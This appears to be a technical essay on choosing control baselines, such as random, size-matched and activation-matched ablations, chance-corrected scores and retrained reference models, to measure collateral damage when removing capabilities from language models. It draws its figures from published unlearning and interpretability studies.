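# Choosing baselines for collateral damage when removing capabilities from AI models

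## What a specific removal has to show

Capability removal means making an AI model lose one ability or body of knowledge while keeping the rest. Most of the work concerns large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers want removal mainly for safety. A model that can help a student with cell biology may also hold knowledge that would help someone make a virus more dangerous, and the developer would like to release the model without that knowledge. Authors and publishers may also want removal so that a model no longer retains their books or articles.

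The target capability is the ability the developer wants to remove. Researchers represent it with a forget set, which is data they use to remove the capability or to test whether the removal worked. A retain set represents what the model should still be able to do.

A lower score on the forget set is easy to get, because almost any damage to a model lowers almost every score. Collateral damage is any loss the intervention causes outside the target. It is called general degradation when it spreads over most abilities and the target falls only because everything falls. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) raises the concern that the poor forget-set predictions sought from its own method might come from a "generally degraded model". Ruling that out requires comparisons, and the choice of comparison determines what a result can show.

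### The kinds of intervention

A common way to remove a capability is to fine-tune the model, which means training the finished model a little further, with an objective that rewards failure on the forget set. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used a loss with two terms. One pushes the model's activations (the numbers passed between its layers) away from their old values on hazardous text, and the other penalizes any change in them on ordinary text. They named the method CUT, and later papers use a revised form called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU).

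Ablation means switching off part of a model by setting it to zero or a neutral value. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) scored each neuron by its average activation on the forget set divided by its average on the retain set, then deleted the highest scorers in steps of 2 percent. Other researchers ablate features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that splits a model's activations into many features, each of which is rarely active. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), ablating the two features most specific to a language hurt predictions far more on text in that language than on text in other languages.

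A researcher can project out a direction instead of deleting a unit. If d is a vector of length one in activation space, this replaces an activation x with x − d(dᵀx), which removes only the component of x along d. *LangFIR* (2026) applies this to languages. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, remove directions from the weights after subtracting from those directions whatever they share with the retained abilities.

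Filtering works earlier, by removing documents about the target from the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text without documents on biological threats. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models without viral proteins.

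Confinement keeps the data but controls where in the model the knowledge is stored. Shilov and colleagues reserved a small share of each layer for biology, let articles labeled as biology update only that share during training, and then set it to zero. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into a few removable "experts", the sub-networks that some models divide their work among.

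### What the scores measure

Many of these studies report loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. At each position the model assigns a probability to the token that really came next. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, use the standard definition, the mean cross-entropy per token:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token t, given the tokens before it)

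Loss is measured in nats, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among ten tokens. Because the relationship is exponential, the choice of measure changes how large a result looks. In the largest of Meta's OPT models that Pochinkov and Schoots pruned, perplexity on computer code could rise 64-fold while perplexity on general text doubled, a ratio of 32 to 1. In loss, the same result is a rise of 4.16 nats on code and 0.69 nats on general text, a ratio of 6 to 1.

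The average loss on biology text can also rise without much real forgetting, if a model fails badly on a handful of tokens and predicts the rest as well as ever. Shilov and colleagues therefore plotted the loss on each token, and found a broad upward shift and no cluster of extreme values. They also recalibrated the output probabilities before measuring, since deleting parameters can make the relevant tokens extremely improbable for superficial reasons.

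The two most common tests consist of multiple-choice questions with four options. One is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) by Li and colleagues, which covers knowledge that is a precursor, neighbor or component of something hazardous in biology, cybersecurity or chemistry, but leaves out the most sensitive material. Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions, while *ICCU* (2026) lists 1,273 for biology, 1,987 for cybersecurity and 408 for chemistry, a total of 3,668. A score near 50 percent on 408 questions has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a three-point fall on the chemistry part is weak evidence of a real loss. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to use that knowledge.

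Researchers usually use MMLU to measure what survived the removal. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected its 15,908 questions in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Random guessing gives 25 percent accuracy, and untrained crowd workers scored 34.5 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at 89.8 percent.

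WMDP and MMLU are both four-option multiple-choice tests, so a model that can no longer match an answer to its letter will fall toward 25 percent on both, regardless of what it knows.

### Two questions, two comparisons

If a researcher ablates some neurons and the WMDP score drops, they still have to show whether the drop depended on having chosen those neurons, and what else the model lost. It is easy to answer only one of these questions and claim to have answered both.

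Testing whether the choice of parts or data mattered requires a control that applies the same kind of operation, at the same size, to parts or data chosen without regard to the target capability. If the intervention ablates neurons, the control can ablate an equal number of random neurons. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) fine-tunes only certain components and, as a control, fine-tunes randomly chosen components with the same number of parameters. For data filtering, the control is a model trained with an equal number of random documents removed.

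Comparing a targeted ablation with a random one can change a study's conclusion. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), ablating the 1 percent of units that responded most to a grammatical pattern cut accuracy on it by 7.61 percent on average, against 1.68 percent for random units, so the selected units mattered more for that pattern than random ones did. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), ablating selected hidden states also lowered accuracy, but ablating random ones lowered it by virtually the same amount, so the drop was not evidence that the selected states were special.

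Checking whether the model lost other capabilities requires a retain set, which a control intervention cannot replace. Selected units may affect the target capability more than random ones simply because they matter to everything the model does, so a result of 7.61 against 1.68 doesn't rule out that the model also lost its ability to do arithmetic.

A good retain score cannot replace the control either. *LACUNA* (2026) cites work by Hase and colleagues in which the success of unlearning did not depend causally on targeting the parameters that a localization method had picked out. Das and Roy cite a similar finding, that parameters attributed to the target are not uniquely required for forgetting it. A researcher could locate "the biology neurons", fine-tune only those, see biology fall while MMLU holds, and wrongly credit the localization for a removal that the same training on random neurons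 would have achieved as well.

### Putting the two together

One number can combine the comparisons. Economists know its form as a difference in differences:

S = [target drop − retain drop, under the intervention] − [target drop − retain drop, under the control]

The figures below are invented, in percent correct on four-option questions.

| | Target | Retain | Target drop minus retain drop |
|---|---|---|---|
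| Intervention | 65 → 40 | 60 → 57 | 25 − 3 = 22 |
| Control | 65 → 62 | 60 → 57 | 3 − 3 = 0 |

Here S is 22 − 0 = 22 points. The control term is there because one test's score may drop more easily than the other's. If the control had lowered the target score by 10 points and the retain score by 3, then 7 of the 22 points would have come from the target test being more fragile, and S would have been 15.

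Readers need the four drops as well as S, because S alone can be misleading. If an intervention lowers both scores by 3 points, and a control happens to hit something vital and lowers the target score by 3 points and the retain score by 25, then S is 0 − (−22) = 22 again, although the intervention removed almost nothing. Conversely, if random parts do exactly as well as the chosen ones, with drops of 25 on the target and 3 on the retain set in both cases, S is zero even though the model lost the target capability and kept nearly everything else. S measures how much the choice of parts or data contributed to selectivity, which is how much of the target is lost relative to other capabilities.

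### Why the guessing level matters

Accuracy points are a poor unit for measuring selectivity when guessing alone scores 25. If an intervention destroyed the invented model completely, its target score would fall from 65 to 25 and its retain score from 60 to 25. Those drops of 40 and 35 points would look like 5 points of selectivity, even though the model no longer knew anything.

The remedy is to divide each drop by the accuracy that the model had above chance:

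share lost = (before − after) / (before − 25)

For the destroyed model this gives 100 percent on both tests, and the false selectivity disappears. Under the intervention in the table, the target loses 25/40 = 62.5 percent of its above-chance accuracy and the retained ability loses 3/35 = 8.6 percent. Under the control they lose 7.5 and 8.6 percent, so S in these units is 55 percentage points. The correction makes sense because, if a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among four, it knows about 53 percent of the answers when it scores 65 and 20 percent when it scores 40.

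This step changes the interpretation of published results. Li and colleagues applied CUT to Zephyr-7B, an open model, and its WMDP score fell from 65.5 to 29.3 on biology and from 42.9 to 24.9 on cybersecurity. Biology fell by twice as many points, but it lost 89 percent of its above-chance accuracy while cybersecurity lost all of it. MMLU, which tests general knowledge, went from 58.5 to 57.0, a loss of about 4 percent of above-chance accuracy. LLMU, a rival method in the same comparison, lowered biology only to 59.5 but lowered MMLU to 45.2. It removed 15 percent of above-chance accuracy on biology and 40 percent on MMLU, which fits general degradation.

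Claims about what a model kept need the same care. If a model's retain score falls from 60 to 57, it has kept 95 percent of its original score, but 91 percent of the part above chance.

The true guessing level may also be higher than 25 percent. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology part of WMDP. If a model has learned to do this, a score of 40 percent could mean it has lost everything it knew about the subject, and the 62.5 percent in the example would be far too low. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

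### The model that never saw the data

Even with good comparisons, a retain set will often show some loss, and evaluators have to decide whether that loss is a fault in the removal. One standard is how well a model retrained from scratch without the forget set performs on the same retain set.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the term "machine unlearning" is overused, and would reserve it for edits that match, exactly or approximately, the result of retraining without the data to be forgotten. Let D be the training data and F the forget set, here an exactly specified part of D. Because training involves chance, retraining on D without F yields a distribution of possible models. Unlearning is exact if the edited model follows that distribution, and approximate if it comes within a stated tolerance of it under a stated distance, whether between weights or between behaviors.

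Their argument about side effects follows from the definition. Training on F can build skills, which they call derived capabilities, that reach well beyond the examples in F. A model retrained without F lacks such a skill to the extent that the skill depended on F, so an edited model that matches the retrained one must lack it to the same extent. In their example, a developer trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission. If the model refuses to reproduce those solutions but keeps the general mathematical skill it gained from them, the data still influences it. By this standard, some loss outside the target is correct, and a method that prevents that loss has not unlearned the data, even if the method is useful.

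How much collateral damage the standard allows depends on the subject, and measuring it requires a retrained model. When Shilov and colleagues filtered biology articles out of Wikipedia, the resulting model predicted text on medicine, chemistry and the environment somewhat worse than a model trained on everything. But when Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of training, loss on other proteins changed by at most 0.008 nats, which was statistically equivalent to zero within a margin of 0.02. The retrained reference would therefore not justify an editing method that made a protein model worse on non-viral proteins.

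The reference model also shows when a removal has gone too far. In *MUSE*, Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one model on both a forget set and a retain set of news articles, and another on the retain set only, which approximates full retraining with less compute. The retain-only model still scored 33.1 on questions about the forget articles, compared with 63.9 for the model trained on both sets. On the retained articles, the two models scored 55.0 and 55.2. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget set badly, scored 0 on both sets of questions, but it would have ranked first if the study had measured only forgetting. Wybitul and colleagues used a reference model to decide when to stop unlearning. They stopped once loss on biology slightly exceeded that of a model trained without biology, because they read any further rise as degradation.

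Few groups can afford to retrain a large model to check an edit, so Yoon and colleagues accept substitutes, such as a smaller-scale retraining experiment or the last checkpoint before the model trained on the data in question, if the study says which one it used. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that comparing outputs is not enough, because an edited model can match the baseline's outputs while its activations still contain recoverable traces of what was removed.

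A more serious objection is that developers may not want the retrained model. It may still answer a dangerous question because the same facts appear in other documents, and it may have lost abilities that customers pay for. Li and colleagues wanted to remove hazardous knowledge and keep as much general science as possible, so they counted the sharp drops in performance on introductory virology and computer security against CUT. Yoon and colleagues classify WMDP as a test of capability suppression because it defines what a model should not know rather than a particular set of training documents.

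Both aims are legitimate, but a score that counts as damage under one can be correct under the other. In the invented example, the retain score fell from 60 to 57. A developer who wants to keep everything useful should count those three points as damage. But if a model retrained without the forget set would also score 57, an edited model that stayed at 60 would be wrong by the standard of Yoon and colleagues.

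## Random interventions of the same size

The simplest control applies the same operation to randomly chosen parts of the model. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used this control on GPT-2-XL, an older language model, in *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*. One of their tests was implicit causality, the tendency to continue "Gary scared Anna because" with something about Gary and "Gary feared Anna because" with something about Anna. They scored how strongly the model preferred the right continuation over the wrong one, and the intact model averaged 0.60. Zeroing the 5 neurons that contributed most to this preference cut the score to 0.24, and zeroing the top 50 cut it to 0.04. Zeroing 5 random neurons left the score at 0.60, and zeroing 50 random neurons lowered it to 0.57.

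Duan and colleagues chose the neurons using half of the sentences and measured the damage on the other half. Using the same sentences for both steps would have given the chosen neurons an advantage over random ones, because the selection would partly reflect quirks of those sentences.

### Drawing the random sets

Suppose a targeted ablation switches off k neurons and lowers the forget-set score by T points. The researcher restores the model, draws k neurons at random from the rest of it, switches those off and records the new drop. They repeat this R times with a fresh draw each time. If b of the R random drops are at least as large as T, then

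p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

Here p is the chance of a drop at least as large as T if the targeted neurons were another random draw. The added 1s count the targeted set among the draws, so p can never be zero.

With R draws, the smallest possible p is 1/(R + 1). Three random seeds therefore cannot give a p below 0.25, however large the gap looks. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws, 0.01 takes at least 99 and 0.001 takes at least 999. A researcher who tests 20 capabilities and divides the 0.05 threshold by 20 to limit false positives needs at least 399 draws for each capability. More draws are needed if any random set matches the targeted one. With 19 draws, a single match raises p to 0.10.

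With few draws, a researcher can instead report how many standard deviations the targeted drop lies above the average random drop. That figure is hard to interpret if random drops don't follow a bell curve, and they may well not, because most draws affect nothing vital but a rare one does. An ablation study needs one evaluation run per draw, but fine-tuning or data filtering needs a training run per draw, which usually makes hundreds of draws impractical.

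A single random draw can be misleading. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed random fractions of the weight matrices in small language models and compared the resulting text with the speech of people with brain damage. In one check, they zeroed 75 percent of a matrix with five different random masks and measured surface features of the output, such as length and repetition. Texts from models with different kinds of matrix damaged were 2.51 units apart on average, compared with 2.42 units when the same matrix was damaged with different masks. On these features, the choice of mask therefore mattered almost as much as the choice of matrix.

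### What counts as the same size

Duan and colleagues matched the number of neurons, which is enough when the components are similar. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Li and Subramani studied attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which are much larger and process each position separately. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are about 4 percent of these components but up to 41 percent of the ones that matter for a task. A random set with the same number of components would consist mostly of heads, and the targeted set could have a larger effect just because it is bigger. Li and Subramani therefore drew random sets with the same numbers of heads and blocks as the targeted set.

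Choosing neurons by weight norm, the overall magnitude of their weights, gives a harder control than choosing them at random. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) zeroed random neurons in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from 74.8 to 68.8 percent. Zeroing the same number of neurons with the largest weights cut it to 10.8 percent. A targeted ablation of that size that lowered the score to 40 percent would look powerful compared with the random control but weak compared with the weight-norm control.

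The natural measure of a projection's size is rank, the number of independent dimensions it removes. This can be lower than the number of directions a researcher lists, since some may be linear combinations of others. Two projections of equal rank can still change activations by different amounts, because activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others.

A researcher can also match interventions by how much they disturb the model. A common measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities of the edited and intact models, which is zero when the two agree. Roll and colleagues paired 96 lesions of feed-forward matrices with lesions of attention matrices in the same model and layer that had nearly the same KL divergence. The paired lesions still produced different symptoms, with a median distance of 28.3 percentage points between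 their profiles. The distance was 27.2 points when they also matched the change in the model's final activations. Some of this distance must be noise, because each profile is based on only 20 prompts, but a difference in the lesions' strength does not seem to explain the different symptoms.

Researchers have to measure disturbance on neutral text. If they measure it on the forget set and strengthen the control until it matches the targeted intervention, the two will do equal damage there, leaving no difference to compare.

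The right definition of size depends on which alternative explanation the researcher wants to rule out. Matching the number of neurons rules out the explanation that any k neurons would have had the same effect. Matching layer and module type as well rules out the explanation that any k neurons in those places would have had it. Only matching the disturbance rules out the explanation that any change this large would have had it.

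### Amnesic probing

The best-documented case of a random control changing a conclusion comes from research on grammatical information in language models. Researchers often train a simple classifier, or probe, to read a property such as part of speech from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested for this by removing the property from the activations and checking whether the model became worse at predicting words.

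They removed each property with Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier for the property, projects out the directions the classifier relies on, and trains a new classifier on what is left. It repeats this until a classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common class. Each round removes up to one direction per class, so a property with 41 classes uses up directions quickly. The model was BERT, whose activations have 768 dimensions.

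Elazar and colleagues added two controls. The first removed an equal number of random directions. For the second, they restored the property by attaching a code for the correct label to each edited activation, then retrained the output layer and checked whether word prediction recovered. If it does not recover, the projection removed more than the property. Recovery is weaker evidence that only the property was removed, since the model may use the labels to make up for other losses, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge.

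In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and the intact model was right 94.1 percent of the time. Removing fine-grained part of speech lowered its accuracy to 12.3 percent, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 56.5 percent, so Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT uses part of speech. They also concluded that it does not use information about where phrases begin, because removing that information did not hurt word prediction, even though a probe could read it with 85.1 percent accuracy.

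Restoring the labels brought accuracy back to 92.7 percent for fine-grained part of speech but only 73.8 percent for syntactic role (subject, object and so on). Giving the labels to an undamaged BERT raises its accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so a full recovery would have reached 97 or 98 percent. Both results fell short of that, which means INLP had also removed other information.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the six properties and added two newer removal methods. Mean projection finds the direction from the average activation of the other classes to the average of each class, then projects out all these directions in one step. LEACE also works in one step and provably removes everything a linear classifier could use. Each needed 41, 45 and 12 directions for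 the three properties, while INLP used 779, 765 and 240.

Word-prediction accuracy in percent, after targeted removal and after random removal:

| Removal method | Syntactic role | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, Elazar and colleagues | 7.1 / 12.3 | 12.3 / 56.5 | 61.9 / 89.7 |
| INLP, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
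| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In the repeat, random directions did more damage than INLP for two of the three properties. Mean projection and LEACE did more damage than their random controls every time. They also passed the restoration test more convincingly than INLP. For syntactic role, accuracy returned to 96.8 percent after mean projection and 96.6 percent after LEACE, compared with 87.1 percent after INLP.

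This undermines conclusions drawn from INLP, because the argument that BERT uses a property rests entirely on targeted removal hurting more than random removal. The conclusion for fine part of speech also reversed when the study was repeated. The number of rounds INLP needs depends partly on the classifier's random starting values, which should not determine a finding about BERT. INLP removed 585 directions in the original study and 765 in the repeat. Removing 585 random directions left 56.5 percent accuracy, while removing 765 left 4.9 percent. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite INLP without mentioning either alternative.

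The failed control, however, removed more than the intervention did. Independent random directions almost never overlap, so 779 of them cover all 768 dimensions and should erase the activations entirely. INLP's directions did overlap, and they lowered the rank of the activations from 739 to 110. An accuracy of 4.7 percent is probably what BERT scores with blank activations. In a version of the original experiment that hid the word from BERT, INLP removed 820 directions, and targeted and random removal both scored exactly 4.67 percent. The repeat therefore removed too much to show whether INLP's directions were better than random ones.

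Mean projection has the opposite mismatch, with the random intervention smaller than the targeted one. After removing 41 random directions, the activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the originals, where 1 means no change of direction. Removing the 41 targeted directions lowered it to 0.83. A stricter control would remove more random directions until the similarity also fell to 0.83.

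The original claim that BERT uses part of speech seems right, but the reported size of the effect does not. Removing fine-grained part of speech lowered accuracy by 82 points with INLP, 29 with mean projection and 23 with LEACE. The repeat used only one model and single runs.

### Adding sentences that should not change

A random control is more informative when the researcher also applies it to retained material. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, did so while looking for SAE features that detect bad grammar. They used BLiMP, a collection of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that differ in one word. For each of 13 grammatical phenomena, they ranked the features by how much more active they were on the ungrammatical sentences and ablated the top ones (15 for GPT-2). In a separate run, they ablated the same number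 of random features, drawn from those whose activity differed at all between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

If a feature detects an error and makes the model treat the sentence as unlikely, then ablating it should make the ungrammatical sentence more probable and leave the grammatical one alone. Hardy and Padó turned this into three criteria:

- The log-probability of ungrammatical sentences rises, and rises more than under random ablation.
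- The log-probability of grammatical sentences changes by less than 0.05, and no differently than under random ablation.
- After the ablation the model finds the ungrammatical sentence more probable than its partner, by a wider margin than after random ablation.

Of the 78 combinations of six models and 13 phenomena, 59 met the first criterion, with statistical support, in at least one layer. Twelve met the second and 15 met the third. Only one combination, in GPT-2, met all three in the same layer.

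The first criterion misses effects on grammatical sentences, as subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 shows. Targeted ablation raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.263, while random ablation lowered it by 0.021. But targeted ablation also raised the log-probability of grammatical sentences by 0.229. By the difference in differences used for S, only 0.03 of the 0.28 advantage over random features was specific to errors. For quantifiers, 0.31 of the 0.49 advantage was specific to errors, but grammatical sentences still changed too much to meet the second criterion.

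The third criterion is stricter than it needs to be. Hardy and Padó wanted to know whether ablation affects ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones, but their formula requires the model's preference to reverse. Ablation for determiner-noun agreement ("these book") raised ungrammatical sentences by 0.185 and grammatical ones by 0.046. This was significantly more selective than the random control, but it failed the criterion because the model still preferred the grammatical version. Failures on the second criterion are therefore better evidence against dedicated error detectors than failures on the third.

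Their significance tests also compare the targeted features with a random set sentence by sentence. A small p-value therefore indicates that the two sets differ reliably across sentences, but not how many other random sets would have done as well as the targeted one. Reaching their threshold of 0.00025 by ranking the targeted set among random sets would take 3,999 random draws.

### Keystone neurons

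Ji and colleagues provide the clearest case of an intervention that does more damage than every random control but is not specific to any capability. They gave a model four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a task in another language. Within each weight matrix, they selected the neurons that were among the most active on all four prompts, then zeroed a growing share of them until the model failed. They call the resulting set keystone neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the set contains 90 neurons, or 0.0072 percent of the total, counting each row or column of a weight matrix as one neuron.

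Accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in percent, where MGSM consists of mathematics problems in several languages and EvalPlus of programming tasks:

| Neurons zeroed | MMLU | MATH500 | MGSM | EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 49.6 | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| 90 random | 70.6 | 48.6 | 77.0 | 54.5 |
| 90 random, all from one type of matrix | 70.2–71.8 | 45.0–49.8 | 76.4–79.6 | 52.6–54.8 |
| 90 with the largest weights | 67.6 | 29.5 | 64.5 | 44.3 |
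| 14,272 random | 49.7 | 13.0 | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| 144,064 random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 keystone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

It took about 1,600 times as many random neurons to do the same damage. Suppose a researcher had found these 90 neurons while looking for mathematical ability, as could easily happen because they are highly active on mathematics. Zeroing them reduces the MATH500 score from 49.6 percent to zero, while zeroing random neurons, random neurons in the same type of matrix, or neurons with large weights leaves much of the ability in place. Every control in the table would support the claim that these are the mathematics neurons, but the claim would be wrong because zeroing them also destroys the model's other abilities.

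Beating a random control shows that the targeted neurons are important, but not that they are specific to the capability being removed, and drawing more random sets would not help. A random set of 90 neurons has roughly a 1 in 150 chance of including even one keystone neuron, so the drops from random sets stay small and the targeted set gets an excellent p-value. The p-value is correct, but only the scores on the other benchmarks show that the damage extends beyond the targeted capability.

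An MMLU score of zero is below the 25 percent that guessing would give. The models had to write out an answer in a set format, and they evidently stopped producing usable ones. In Qwen3-8B, all four scores fell to zero while perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, so that model may have kept more knowledge than its benchmark scores reflect. In the Llama model, perplexity rose from 11.8 to 522, which leaves little doubt that the model was damaged generally.

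The random ablations in the same study show why the control is still worth running. Zeroing 126 random neurons in Qwen3-8B lowered the MATH500 score from 94.2 to 63.8 percent, while MMLU went from 82.1 to 82.4 percent. On these two tests, the random ablation looks like a selective removal of mathematical ability.

Li and Subramani found a less extreme version of the keystone problem. For each of six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, they used an automated method to find the components that matter most, known as a circuit. Ablating a task's circuit generally hurt it more than ablating a random set of the same size and composition. They then ablated the circuits of the other five tasks and computed

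specificity gap = drop on a task from ablating its own circuit − average drop on it from ablating the other circuits

The gap was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. The circuits shared many MLP blocks, so ablating any one circuit did similar harm. When Li and Subramani built circuits from single neurons, performance on a task fell far more when they ablated its own circuit than when they ablated another task's. Parts that the same method selects for a different capability are therefore a stricter control than random parts, because they are likely to be important too.

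### The value that replaces the deleted one

Ablation replaces the value of one part of a model with another value, usually zero, the part's average over a dataset (mean ablation) or its value on some other input (resampling). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of damage that this causes. Deletion is the loss of information that the part carried about the input, and only this damage measures how much the part matters. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which may give later layers wrong information or put them in a state that never occurred in training.

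To isolate it, they search for the constant a that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average loss of the ablated model, measured against the intact model's predictions

No replacement value chosen without regard to the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, because a random value does the average of the damage that its possible values would do as constants. Any damage beyond this minimum is therefore spoofing. Li and Janson tested the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2-small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should answer "John". For the median component, the minimum damage was 11.1 percent of the damage from zeroing, so zeroing overstated the component's importance about ninefold. The minimum was 17.7 percent of the damage from resampling and 33.0 percent of the damage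 from mean ablation.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared replacement values on randomly chosen neurons, which makes their results directly relevant to random controls. These are the results for Mistral 7B with half of its attention neurons ablated, averaged over three random selections:

| Replacement | Next-token accuracy (%) | Loss (nats) |
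|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 60.1 | 1.89 |
| The neuron's most common value | 51.3 | 2.35 |
| Mean | 49.7 | 2.43 |
| Zero | 48.0 | 2.49 |
| Resampled from random tokens | 26.1 | 4.71 |
| Resampled from generated text | 17.9 | 5.88 |

Resampling was far worse than zeroing here, while Li and Janson found the reverse for the median component. Differences in set-up probably explain the disagreement. Pochinkov and colleagues resampled from unrelated text, and zeroing changes most attention neurons little because their values are centered near zero. Li and Janson replaced the output of whole components and resampled from sentences of the same kind. The ranking can also change with the amount removed. In RoBERTa, another model in the comparison, resampling from random tokens gave the lowest loss of any method once 90 percent of the neurons were removed.

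Spoofing can even look like an improvement. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) set neurons associated with Hindi in its native script to their average values on English text. Perplexity fell to 0.31 of its former level, compared with 0.97 for random neurons. The model had switched to writing fluent English rather than becoming better at Hindi.

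The choice of replacement matters just as much in the reverse experiment, where a researcher keeps only the chosen parts and replaces everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), 33 percent of predictions survived when the other parts were set to zero, and 3 percent when they were replaced with resampled values. Zeroing inflated the result because it also deleted the components that pushed against the prediction. But zeroing can also make the kept parts look worse than mean ablation does. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), a model needed more of its components to keep its performance when the rest were zeroed than when they were mean-ablated.

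A control should therefore use the same replacement value as the targeted ablation, and both are worth repeating with a second value. Li and Subramani repeated theirs with mean ablation, and their conclusions held. But using the same value for both does not guarantee that spoofing cancels out. Keystone neurons have large, steady activations, so setting one to zero moves it much further from its normal value than setting a typical random neuron to zero. Ji and colleagues checked for this by giving the keystone neurons their average activation on a prompt and, separately, by replacing each with a random neuron from the same matrix. All four benchmarks still fell to zero, so zeroing was not the cause in that case. If the random parts are mostly inactive, zeroing them changes little or nothing, so the control must also match the targeted parts on activation.

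## Controls matched on activation frequency and strength

Random ablation is an especially weak control for SAE features, because most features are inactive on any one token and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing. Suppose an SAE has 65,536 features and 100 of them are active on a typical token. Nine features drawn at random would include an active one on only about 1.4 percent of tokens. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated nine features from an SAE of about this size, each active in at least 90 percent of a task's examples. Ablating nine random features would have left almost every example unchanged, so a larger effect from the chosen nine would have shown only that active features matter more than inactive ones.

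Hardy and Padó's random control already left out many silent features. A matched control goes further by pairing each targeted feature with another that is active about as often and as strongly. Activation frequency is the share of tokens on which a feature is active, and strength is its mean activation on those tokens.

### Building a matched set

1. Run the intact model on the evaluation text and record every feature's activation at the positions where the ablation will act. Compute each feature's frequency f and strength s. If the SAE's direction vectors differ in length, multiply s by the length, because ablation removes the activation times the vector.
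2. Take ln f and ln s, then standardize each by subtracting its mean over all active features and dividing by its standard deviation. Call the results x and y.
3. Remove the targeted features, their near-duplicates and the features that never fired from the pool of candidates.
4. For each targeted feature, find the unused candidate with the smallest distance √((x − x′)² + (y − y′)²), where x′ and y′ are the candidate's values.
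5. Reject the pair if x or y differs by more than the caliper, which is the largest difference the researcher allows.
6. Check that the two sets are balanced.
7. Ablate each set in the same way at the same positions, and compare the damage.

Matching uses logarithms because features differ by orders of magnitude. In one set of 26 features that researchers ablated from a Llama model, average activation on ordinary text ranged from about 0.00002 to 0.024. On a linear scale, a few very active features would determine the standard deviation, and all the weaker ones would look alike. On a log scale, a caliper limits the ratio between two features' values. If ln f has a standard deviation of 2, a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations allows a difference of 0.4, or a factor of about 1.5, so a feature active on 1 percent of tokens could be matched with one active on 0.67 to 1.5 percent.

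The control pool must exclude near-duplicates of the target because an SAE can spread one function over several features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes two features in a small model, one active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times on a sample of text, but only 7 times together. Their direction vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the activations raised the score of the same next word by a similar amount. If one were the target and the other its control, removing the control could do much the same damage as removing the target, and a real effect would look unspecific.

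Step 4 matches the targeted features one at a time, so their order affects the result. It makes sense to start with the features that activate most often, because they have the fewest neighbors. The step also returns the same control set every time, because it always takes the nearest candidate. A researcher who needs many sets, such as for the rank test for random ablations, can instead choose at random among the candidates inside the caliper.

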